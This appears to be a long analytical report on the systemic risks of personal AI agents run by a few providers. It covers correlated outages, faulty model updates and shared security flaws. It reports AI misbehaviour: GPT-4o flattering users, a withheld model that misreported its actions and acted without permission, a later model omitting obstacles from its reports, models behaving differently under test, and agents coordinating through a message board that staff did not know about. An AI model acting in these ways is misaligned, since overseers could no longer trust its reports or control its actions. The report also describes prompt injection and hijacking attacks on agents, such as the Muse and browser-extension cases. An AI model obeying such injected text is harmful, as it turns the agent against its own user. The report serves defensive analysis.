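A user whose provider fails can try another one. If the failed provider handled a share s of all use, and all its users move, the load on the remaining providers is multiplied by 1/(1−s). If a provider with 20% of the market fails, the load on the others rises by 25%. At 50% the load doubles, and at 80% it grows fivefold.

When a provider with market share s fails, its rivals can absorb the load if they were using less than 1−s of their capacity beforehand. For example, three providers might have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, each running at 60% of its capacity. If the smallest fails, the other two rise to 75%. If the middle one fails, the others rise to 86%, which is tight but workable. If the largest fails, the others would need 120% of their capacity, so they slow down or fail too, and software retries then add to the load.

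Muse accounts for 53% of agent orders on Forter's network. If it also carried 53% of the total computing load, which nobody has shown, an outage that moved all of its load to rivals would multiply theirs by 2.1.

Not everyone will move, of course. If only a fraction m of the stranded users do, the multiplier is 1 + m·s/(1−s), and the two smaller providers in the example can cope as long as no more than two-thirds of the largest one's users turn up. Most people with a personal agent probably wouldn't switch during a three-hour outage, because the second agent would need permission to use their accounts and would know nothing about them. Businesses are different. Many route requests through a gateway that moves all their traffic to another model within seconds, and Tauschek warns that this can overload the remaining service just as everyone needs it. Making personal agents easier to switch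 would help each user, but it would also bring their behaviour closer to that of the gateways. (Backup designs that allow for this come later, with the other engineering measures.)

Switching to a backup can also fail without any overload. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support website moved to another region as planned. But a system that holds account details began returning wrong data, and the website locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the website to keep working if that system didn't respond, but not if it returned wrong data.

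### 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, three of the largest AI services had problems simultaneously. Times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | an "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | an outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT | about 14:30 | 16:55 | a routing error |

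All three were therefore failing for at least some users for about an hour and three-quarters. Anthropic had found the cause of Claude's errors by 13:41, according to updates that IsDown (2026) collected, but two models were still unreliable two hours later. It is doubtful whether Gemini also had an outage. Users complained about it and outside monitors recorded failures between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google never confirmed an incident, so the OECD's record of four simultaneous outages slightly overstates the evidence.

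People immediately suspected that the three outages had a common cause, and two of them, Grok's and Claude's, may well have started in xAI's data centres. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent computing power from xAI, which now also goes by SpaceXAI. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Claude's errors began within seven minutes of Grok's, and losing one rented data centre out of several would explain why Claude failed only partly.

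Neither company has confirmed this. WIRED reported that Anthropic cited no outside cause for its problems, and "infrastructure issue" could just as well mean a fault in Anthropic's own network. Such a fault had disrupted Claude in March, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

The timing is still hard to explain by chance. If Anthropic has 24 incidents a month, as it did in January, and they start at random times, the chance that one starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 1 in 130. More incidents happen when American offices open and engineers make changes, which might raise the chance to about 1 in 40. Something in Memphis probably caused both outages.

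ChatGPT's trouble began about an hour later, which fits the idea that Claude and Grok users overloaded it by switching, but there may have been too few of them. If Claude and Grok together had a tenth as many users as ChatGPT and all of them switched, ChatGPT's load would rise by only 10%. Automated coding could have added more load than the number of users suggests, because one programmer's agents can use as much computing power as a great many people asking questions. However, OpenAI blamed a routing error at the time, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI has since published a write-up.

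Coincidence is a more plausible explanation here than it first appears. OpenAI's 14 incidents in January lasted a little over three hours each on average. At that rate, an outage of the same length as Grok's has about a 1 in 8 chance of overlapping with an OpenAI incident. That figure is somewhat high for this case, because most of the January incidents were surely smaller than this one, which affected 15 parts of ChatGPT. No one has found another shared supplier, either. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major failures at the time.

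The flood explanation is more plausible when the biggest service fails first. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier Tuesday when ChatGPT was down for almost three hours, while Claude and the search service Perplexity had shorter problems that morning. A small share of ChatGPT's users could easily overload a much smaller rival, though nobody established that this happened.

Outages that occur close together may have separate causes. Within about a week in November 2026, faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Several appeared to come from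 routine updates or security patches.

The outages may be connected more weakly, through hurried patching. AI tools are finding security flaws faster, so companies are patching faster, and each hurried patch could break something. That would make outages more common everywhere, even if none caused another. Two providers that patch the same flaw in the same week could also fail together without sharing a supplier. This may be why Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more frightening because they weren't attacks.

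Microsoft's outage on 11 November also shows that agents need more than a working model. It interrupted both Outlook and Copilot, the company's AI assistant. An agent from any other provider would have kept running, but it couldn't have read or sent its user's Outlook email.

### What changes when agents do the work

When a chatbot fails, the user loses an answer, but an agent may fail halfway through making changes. If it cancels a flight and the model stops before it books the replacement, the user is worse off than if the agent had never begun. Tauschek makes this point about office agents, where one failed request can involve minutes of work and several changes already made.

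Such outages have already affected coding agents. Cursor, a programming tool that runs partly on Claude, warned users of "failed Agent turns" on 3 September (Pingoru, 2026). Two weeks later, during an outage of ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks, some tasks failed to start and others failed while running (Pingoru, *Elevated errors affecting ChatGPT Work mode*, 2026). Tasks that fail to start are the lesser problem, because the user only has to ask again.

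If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users gives it four tasks a day and each task takes ten minutes (both guesses), an outage at an average moment would interrupt about 69,000 tasks. Perhaps 1 in 100 of those would be between two steps that need to happen together, like cancelling a flight and booking a new one, which would leave about 700 people with a real problem.

If tasks can't survive an interruption, a one-minute outage cuts off the same 69,000 tasks as a three-hour one. Ten one-minute outages in a month would cut off ten times as many, and the provider could still report 99.98% uptime. Uptime is therefore a poor guide to this kind of harm, and an agent's users may be better off with a service that has rare long outages than with one that has frequent short ones.

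Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an action succeeded. If the connection drops just after it submits an order, trying again could buy the item twice, and not trying again could mean never buying it. A false error message makes this harder. An agent that received OpenAI's mistaken "over the limit" message on 2 June could reasonably have told its principal to wait or to buy a bigger plan.

Outages also cause harm by interrupting work that nobody sees. A principal who relies on a dot to spot a jump in the internet bill has no reason to notice when it stops checking, because they also hear nothing when the bill is normal. For most standing duties, a three-hour delay is harmless. It matters when the duty has a fixed time, such as buying tickets when they go on sale or replying to a landlord by noon. A morning outage will affect everyone with a deadline before lunch that day.

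An outage can also leave an agent running but unable to reach its data. According to OpenAI (2026), maintenance in one region took down a database for its identity service on 19 July, and for just under an hour some users had errors with their files and with connectors, which link to other apps. An agent that can't reach its memory or its principal's email isn't much use, and may be risky if it keeps working. For instance, it might accept store credit that its principal never wants, because it can no longer look up that preference. Some problems also outlast the outage itself. After the one on 3 September, OpenAI warned that some people who control Codex from a phone might have to pair the phone again.

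People can take over by hand, but they may be out of practice. There is little evidence on this so far. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, collects posts from 3 September, including one from a user alarmed at "how much we've stopped using our own brains", but a few posts are weak evidence about a population. A more ordinary problem is that someone who has left their car insurance to an agent for two years may not know which company it is with or when the policy runs out.

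An outage that stops agents can also stop the call centres that users would phone instead. Many companies run their call centres on Amazon Connect, which is part of AWS. During the October 2025 AWS outage, callers to some of those companies got busy tones or dead air, and some staff couldn't sign in to answer calls. If an agent provider depended on the same AWS region, its users could lose their agents and phone support at the same time.

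Recovery from an outage can cause further problems. Each agent returns with a backlog of missed tasks, and unless the agents are told to wait, they will all start at once. OpenAI (2026) describes a half-hour outage it caused this way on 4 March, when its scheduler ran delayed jobs together and reduced the capacity available to its models. Millions of returning agents could cause a similar outage at an airline or a pharmacy that had no part in the original fault.

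Some of the delayed actions will also be out of date. A ticket's price may have changed, or the principal may have given up waiting and bought it personally, so the agent buys a second one. Dots ask the principal to confirm each payment, which should catch many of these mistakes. But after a three-hour outage the requests will arrive together, and a person with a dozen to review is likely to read each one less carefully.

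## Model updates that change every agent at once

A faulty model update can change what every agent does without taking any of them offline, so it can be harder to notice than an outage. For example, an agent that has always turned down store credit might start accepting it, even though its user changed no settings. Every other agent could start doing the same while the provider's status page still showed 100% uptime.

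### What a provider can change

A provider can alter an agent's behaviour in four main ways without the principal doing anything. The most thorough is to replace the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. An engineer can edit the system instructions much more quickly, in minutes. The provider's software adds these instructions to every conversation, such as an order to keep replies short. The provider can also change the routing, which decides which model and which server handle each request. Finally, it can change the tool permissions in the agent software, which set what an agent may do. For example, OpenAI could let a dot's background work send emails as well as read them.

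The usual protection is a staged rollout. After testing a change internally, engineers give it to perhaps 1% of users and compare their complaints, errors and abandoned tasks with those of people on the old version. If nothing looks wrong, they widen it to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. At the 1% stage, a fault harms a hundredth as many people per day as it would after full release.

A one-line edit to the instructions can reach as many people as new weights can, though new weights are the more obvious thing to test this way. Only one of the four incidents below came from new weights.

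### Faults that reached the public

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

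Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and tried it on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. None of the tests required for release measured flattery.

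By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so people who noticed a difference had little information to explain it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions and compared them before and after the rollback. Outsiders have no similar way to check for changes in the model's weights.

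xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people publicly on the social network X, and changes to its instructions caused two incidents in 2025. By xAI's account, someone made an unauthorised edit at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. This stopped within about a day. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process, and promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. (Deliberate steering by the provider itself is a separate problem, which comes later.)

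At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplies Grok's instructions, which restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok wrote extremist replies to extremist posts and praised Hitler. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X the following afternoon, after about 16 hours. The company stressed that the underlying model had not changed, but the instructions alone were enough to cause this behavior.

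The faults in Anthropic's Claude models that summer were harder to notice and lasted much longer. According to Anthropic's explanation in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), a routing bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long documents from 5 August. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to have their next one sent there.

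Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic had triggered the second bug by removing an old workaround it thought it no longer needed.

Users complained for weeks before Anthropic worked out what was happening. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Two of the bugs affected only the Google chips, so using several kinds limited their reach but also made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic gave 4 and 5 September as the dates of two of the fixes (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found all the causes by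 12 September and closed the incident on the 17th.

| Incident | What changed | Who could be affected | Time to recognise it | Time to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | about 3 days | about 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | People addressing Grok on X | within a day or so | about a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions | People addressing Grok on X | less than 16 hours | 16 hours, by switching replies off |
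| Claude, August 2025 | Routing and server software | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour | over 3 weeks | about a month for most of it |

In these four incidents, the more embarrassing the fault, the sooner the company fixed it. Four incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but the likely reason is that people post screenshots of a chatbot praising Hitler and not of a slightly worse answer. Much of what a personal agent does is similarly unlikely to attract attention, and the person it acts for may never look at it.

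### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's checks stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was better in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work (quoted in Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*).

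Overstepping by a personal agent is worse when the agent also gives a false account of what it did. The provider learns of overstepping through complaints, and a misled user has no reason to complain until a bill or an angry reply arrives. OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra the day after cancelling GPT-6.1. Without the cancellation, dots might well have been running GPT-6.1 within weeks.

The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block releases over behaviour such as deception, even if user trials looked good. Nearly 17 months later, OpenAI blocked a release on those grounds shortly before its planned launch.

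It is harder to know which faults OpenAI considers serious enough to block a release. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the company's safety summary (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Leaving out an obstacle is milder than misreporting an action, so this release may be consistent with the September decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but those instructions are part of Codex, so other software that uses GPT-6.2 would need its own. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the September decision but objects to a private company making it.

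GPT-6.1's faults were at least common enough to show up in testing. A rare fault is much harder to catch.

### How large a trial needs to be

Suppose an update makes agents fail badly in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, for instance by sending a private message to the wrong contact. If failures are independent and occur at rate p, the chance that a trial of n tasks includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

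If a fault in an update causes one failure per 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 tasks, or roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If the provider's agents carry out a billion tasks a day, the fault will cause 10,000 failures every day after full release.

Muse would handle about 10 million tasks a day if each daily user gave it four, so a 1% rollout would take three days to cover 300,000 tasks. At a provider with a billion tasks a day, a 1% rollout would cover that many in 43 minutes. This is an advantage of size, because a small provider might wait months for the same evidence.

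But a trial catches a failure only if someone notices it. If users and staff recognise only one failure in ten, the trial needs 3 million tasks rather than 300,000. Claude's routing bug, for example, lasted a month even though it affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, about 370 requests had a 95% chance of including a misrouted one, and Claude must have received that many almost immediately.

Agents also make mistakes that the update didn't cause, and these can hide a new fault. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 tasks already go wrong in a similar way, and the update raises this to 101. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 160 million tasks on each version. Collecting that many would take Muse a month, with half of all its users on the faulty update.

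A trial is less likely to catch a fault that affects the same people each time. Suppose a fault affects only users with two accounts at the same bank, and they make up 1 in 100,000 users. If 1,000 people carry out the 10,000 trial tasks, the chance that the trial includes even one of those users is only 1%.

The provider also has to release the same version that it tested. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks, and that OpenAI suggested some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Those changes may well have helped, but the same testers would also have missed a late change that broke something.

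### Faults that a staged trial misses

Even a very large trial would miss some faults, partly because the harm comes later. An agent might renew a home insurance policy and enter the wrong year for the roof, and nobody discovers the error until a storm damages the house and the insurer refuses to pay. If a rollout takes two weeks and the first complaint arrives after three months, everyone has had the update for ten or eleven weeks by then. OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

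Other faults appear only on a particular date or during a particular event. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players, which had been on sale for two years, froze because their clock software couldn't handle the last day of a leap year. A two-week trial has only about a 4% chance of including any given day of the year, so it will probably miss a fault in how agents handle the tax deadline, and it could miss one that appears only when an airline cancels hundreds of flights. Simulating that date beforehand would have caught the Zune fault, but engineers can simulate only the dates and events they think of.

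A small trial can also miss harm that occurs only when many agents act together. For example, an update might make ten million agents check a pharmacy's website for appointments at exactly 8 a.m., when the site can handle only a million visits at once. A 1% trial would send 100,000 agents, and the site would work normally. The full release would send all ten million and crash the site, even though each agent behaved as it did in the trial. Checking agents one at a time can also miss what they do jointly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents cooperated for months through a message board that its staff didn't know about.

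Tests before release are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A staged rollout has an advantage here because its tasks are real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tried to get some of that realism before rollout by simulating deployment on its internal Codex traffic. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

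### One correction for everyone

A provider's central control over its model spreads repairs as well as faults. OpenAI's edit on the night of 27 April reduced ChatGPT's flattery without users having to install anything. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, people had to repair many computers by hand. A company that lets people download a model permanently gives up this control. When OpenAI delayed such a release in July 2025, Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

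Suppose ten million people run their own agents, and each week half of those who haven't installed the latest update do so. If the maker issues a fix for a fault in the agents, 625,000 people will still have the fault four weeks later. A central provider could fix all ten million agents in a day. But slow updating protects people from new faults. If the maker withdraws a faulty update after two days, only about 1.8 million people will have installed it, whereas a central provider that skipped a staged rollout would have given it to all ten million.

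Central updates are clearly better for repairing existing faults, including security flaws. For new features, they are better only if the provider releases them slowly. It has little reason to hurry, since most people can wait two weeks for an agent that writes better refund requests. Emergency fixes are harder to handle because they need to go out quickly, so they get the least testing, and a bad one reaches everybody.

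Restoring the old model also helps an agent's users less than a chatbot's. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, people started getting better answers, but restoring an agent's old model wouldn't reinstate a cancelled insurance policy or unsend a message. Some of the fault could also survive in the agent's memory. If a faulty dot had wrongly recorded that its principal was happy with store credit, the restored model would read that entry and keep accepting store credit.

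## Security flaws shared by every agent

A bad update harms people by accident, but an attacker who finds a security flaw can choose when to use it and against whom. Millions of agents running the same software share its flaws, so an attacker has to find each one only once. Security experts debated this risk long before personal agents existed, mostly about Microsoft Windows.

### The argument over Windows

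Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (roughly, operating systems for personal computers) sold in the United States in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that this made one flaw everyone's flaw. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could spread quickly because it barely had to guess what it would find on the next machine. Owning more computers protects a company against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach all of them. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted people to use several operating systems. (Their publisher was a trade association that had already criticised Microsoft during its antitrust case, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.)

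In August 2003, a worm called Blaster used a single Windows flaw to infect more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture* (Stamp, 2004). Microsoft had released a patch almost four weeks before Blaster appeared, but the infected systems had not installed it.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell, thought the argument was too simple. In 2007 the US Air Force wanted its new desktop computers to run almost identical software, and they held a workshop on whether this was wise. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

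- A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a computer. Uniformity helps here, because experts can work out one safe setup and use it everywhere.
- A technology attack exploits a mistake in the software itself. Uniformity makes this worse, because every computer has the same mistake.
- A trust attack uses one compromised computer to get into others that trust it. Diversity makes this worse, because the attacker can pick whichever kind of computer is weakest.

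Birman and Schneider's *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, which randomly rearranges the internals of each copy of a program so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes the next. Schneider acknowledges that this doesn't always work, and that when it does, the attack causes an outage instead of a break-in.

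All three kinds of attack apply to personal agents. A provider can choose safe default settings for ten million people, most of whom would choose worse ones themselves, but a flaw in its agent software is in all ten million agents. A person who uses two agents has to trust both. If each independently has a 10% chance of a break-in over a year and both can read the same email account, an attacker has a 19% chance of getting into that account. Having many providers limits how many people one flaw can affect, but keeping a second agent in case of outages makes a person easier to attack.

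Automated diversity is less useful for agents than for desktop computers. It can protect the ordinary programs around the model, such as the browser, but Schneider notes that it can't stop attacks that exploit the intended meaning of an interface. A model's interface is ordinary language, so a misleading email means the same thing to every copy of the model.

Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later softened the original argument in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, and that computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. He also argues that two systems are little better than one, and that one system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know less.

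Personal agents have less of this accidental variety. Every Muse gets its browser and security software from Meta, so a flaw in either could easily affect more than the 1% of possible victims that Storm reached. Agents still differ in what they read and which accounts they can use, so some attacks work on only some of them.

### Why attackers prefer a big provider

An attack on a provider with ten million users costs about as much to develop as an attack on one with ten thousand, if their software is equally secure. An attack that costs $1 million to develop and earns $5 per victim would bring in $50,000 if it hit every user of the smaller provider and $50 million if it hit every user of the larger one. It would break even at 200,000 victims.

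Splitting the ten million users among five equal providers would barely discourage this attacker. Each provider would still be worth $10 million to the attacker, so attacking all five would earn a profit of $45 million instead of $49 million. Removing the profit would take 50 providers with 200,000 users each, and would work only if each provider needed a new attack. Having five providers would, however, limit the damage from any one flaw to two million people.

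Chapter 5 of Nagaraj and Lee's monograph adds an alternative target. The attacker can attack either the system that all the agents share or a single smaller target. Theorem 5.8 shows that the shared system is the better choice once the number of agents exceeds

K* = (c + Π − c₀ + λv) / (λM)

- c is the cost of attacking the shared system, and c₀ is the cost of attacking the smaller target.
- Π is the expected penalty for attacking the shared system, such as the risk of prison.
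- M is the harm per agent, and v is the harm to the smaller target.
- λ is how much the attacker values each unit of harm. A thief who earns a dollar for each dollar of harm has a λ of 1.

Suppose the thief from the example could instead spend $50,000 to steal $250,000 from a shop. Without penalties, K* is (1,000,000 − 50,000 + 250,000)/5, or 240,000 agents. If an attack on the provider also carries an expected penalty worth $5 million, K* rises to 1.24 million. An attacker who cares only about doing damage, such as a hostile government, has a very high λ, which makes the costs and penalties irrelevant. K* then falls to v/M, or 50,000.

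If big providers attract more attacks, each user's risk grows with the number of other users. In the common-shock model, adding agents doesn't change the expected shortfall per agent, because the chance of a shock is fixed. In Nagaraj and Lee's Corollary 5.10, the attacker chooses how much effort to make, and the chance of a successful attack is proportional to the number of agents until it reaches 100%. If a provider with one million agents has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack on a given day, one with ten million has a 1% chance. The expected shortfall per agent over the worst 1% of days is then ten times as high, even though the agents themselves are no less secure.

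This result depends on the cost of an attack staying fixed as the provider grows, which is doubtful because a bigger provider can spend more on security, and each improvement makes an attack more expensive. If every extra user led the provider to spend enough to raise the attacker's cost by $5, growth would never make it a better target. But Windows, at least, did become a better target as it grew. Microsoft could afford as much security as almost anyone, yet by 2006 it was a huge target for hackers, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

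Past attacks may also be a poor guide to the worst ones. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attackers want money and go after easy targets, so most recorded attacks are small. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole country may appear only once.

### Prompt injection

Many attacks on agents can succeed without a programming mistake. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the agent in Atlas, the company's browser. Asked to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

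Prompt injection works because a model receives its principal's request, the provider's instructions and a stranger's email all as text. Training can teach the model to give them different authority, but this is a learned behavior, not a barrier in the software. A conventional program can keep data and commands apart, so that a customer's name never runs as code. An agent can't ignore everything in an email, because the email also contains information it needs.

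Early attacks were often blunt commands placed on a web page, and newer models are better at ignoring them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. In one example from 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company reorganisation claimed the assistant already had permission to pass on an employee's details. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

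Some companies put a filter in front of the agent to catch malicious text. OpenAI says they usually miss these more developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. For example, an email asking an accountant's agent to forward a tax document could come from a client or a thief.

OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a fooled agent can do, just as a shop caps the refunds its staff can give. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check is meant to block it or ask the user. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of fail before reaching this check because the model refuses. Still, the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

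A low failure rate is less reassuring when everyone has the same agent. If a prompt injection works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who sends it to ten million agents will take over about 10,000 of them. Because anyone can sign up for the same agent, the attacker can also test messages in private, so the first one a victim receives may be the result of hundreds of failed attempts.

### The Muse flaws

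Meta designed Muse assuming that attackers would sometimes fool it. A separate system called Sentinel controls each agent's access to the internet and to connected accounts. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The design is meant to keep passwords and other credentials from the agent.

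On 20 November 2026 the security firm NebuSec published a way around all of these safeguards. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that a malicious web page opened by Muse could alter the user's conversations and stored memories, or copy them to an outside server, without any request for the user's approval. NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's browser with one in Linux, the underlying operating system, to take full control of the virtual machine, including the saved files, stored credentials and Sentinel.

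NebuSec did this in a laboratory demonstration. No one has reported the flaws being used against real users, though the write-up doesn't rule it out. NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed everything before publication, but Meta hadn't publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it, and the fixes are undated. Muse launched on 8 September, so if NebuSec is right, Muse users were exposed for at most 73 days.

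The attack didn't reach any other user's machine or the server that several users' machines share, which is a real success for Meta's design. To take over more machines, an attacker would have had to get each user's Muse to open a malicious page. But if one in 1,000 (an invented rate) of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users had sent their agent to the same page, the attacker would have gained about 2,500 machines a day.

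As with a faulty update, altered memories could outlast the fix, so a changed delivery address might still benefit the attacker weeks later.

Muse had other problems in its first weeks. In September an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, 2026). In October researchers were able to read 6,800 conversations that users had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents, and Meta then suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, 2026).

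### One weakness in five browser products

Using agents from different companies doesn't protect against a shared security flaw if the companies build them in the same way. In September 2026 the firm Forever Security showed that one malicious browser extension could take control of AI features in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) lists them as Gemini Live in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and the Claude in Chrome extension.

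All five products split the assistant into a part in the browser, which can see pages and take actions, and a part on the company's servers, which decides what to do. The browser part accepts commands only from one trusted website, and the extension could pose as that website. On every product except Chrome, the extension could then direct the agent. On Chrome and Comet it could read files on the user's computer, and on Chrome it could also turn on the camera and microphone.

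These were also demonstrations, and each required the victim to have installed the attacker's extension, so the finding is less alarming than the Muse attack, which needed only a web page. But five products from five companies had the same weakness, which is good evidence against measuring diversity by the number of brands. Schneider made a similar point about web standards, which make different companies' products vulnerable in the same way.

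Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, and Forever Security's researcher described it publicly in March. Microsoft didn't fix the related flaw in Edge until 2 July, so for nearly four months anyone could read about the idea while Edge was still vulnerable to a version of it. Bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, totaled about $20,500 for all five products. At $5 per victim, a criminal would need only 4,100 victims to earn as much.

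*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. In one, the firm Manifold Security found another problem with Claude's browser extension. Other extensions could make Claude read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar, and could do so silently if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking". A safer default limits that kind of damage for everyone who never changes the settings, which is the advantage Schneider saw in a uniform configuration.

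### Breaking into the provider

An attacker who got into the provider's systems wouldn't need to fool any agents. The provider stores the agents' memories and usually holds the access tokens for their connected accounts. A token is a long code that lets software into an account without the password. Someone who stole ten million people's tokens could read their email directly, and at 1,000 accounts a second would get through all of them in under three hours.

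The attacker could also change what the agents do, much as an unauthorised edit changed Grok's replies in May 2025. A less obvious edit, such as one that made a personal agent send a copy of every bank statement to an outside address, could go unnoticed for longer.

Virtual machines protect users from one another, but they depend on the software that keeps the machines apart. Schneider called an attack on this software "a high-payoff compromise", because the attacker gains every machine the software hosts. He also said that nobody had yet run hundreds of thousands or millions of simple terminals from a few data centres, so little was known about the risks. Personal agents are close to that arrangement, with phones as the terminals.

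Meta wants to release the Confidential VM by the end of 2026, according to Axios. It should help against theft by hiding users' data even from Meta. It would probably help less against a malicious update, since Meta would still supply the software that runs in it.

A provider that discovers the theft can cancel all the tokens at once. This locks the attacker out, but it also causes another outage, because every agent loses access to its accounts until its principal reconnects them. Phishing would also become easier, because ten million people would be expecting an email asking them to log in again.

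### Spread from agent to agent

A compromised agent could also pass the attack on to other agents, for example by emailing people whose agents then read the message. The attacker would not have to reach each agent directly or break into the provider.

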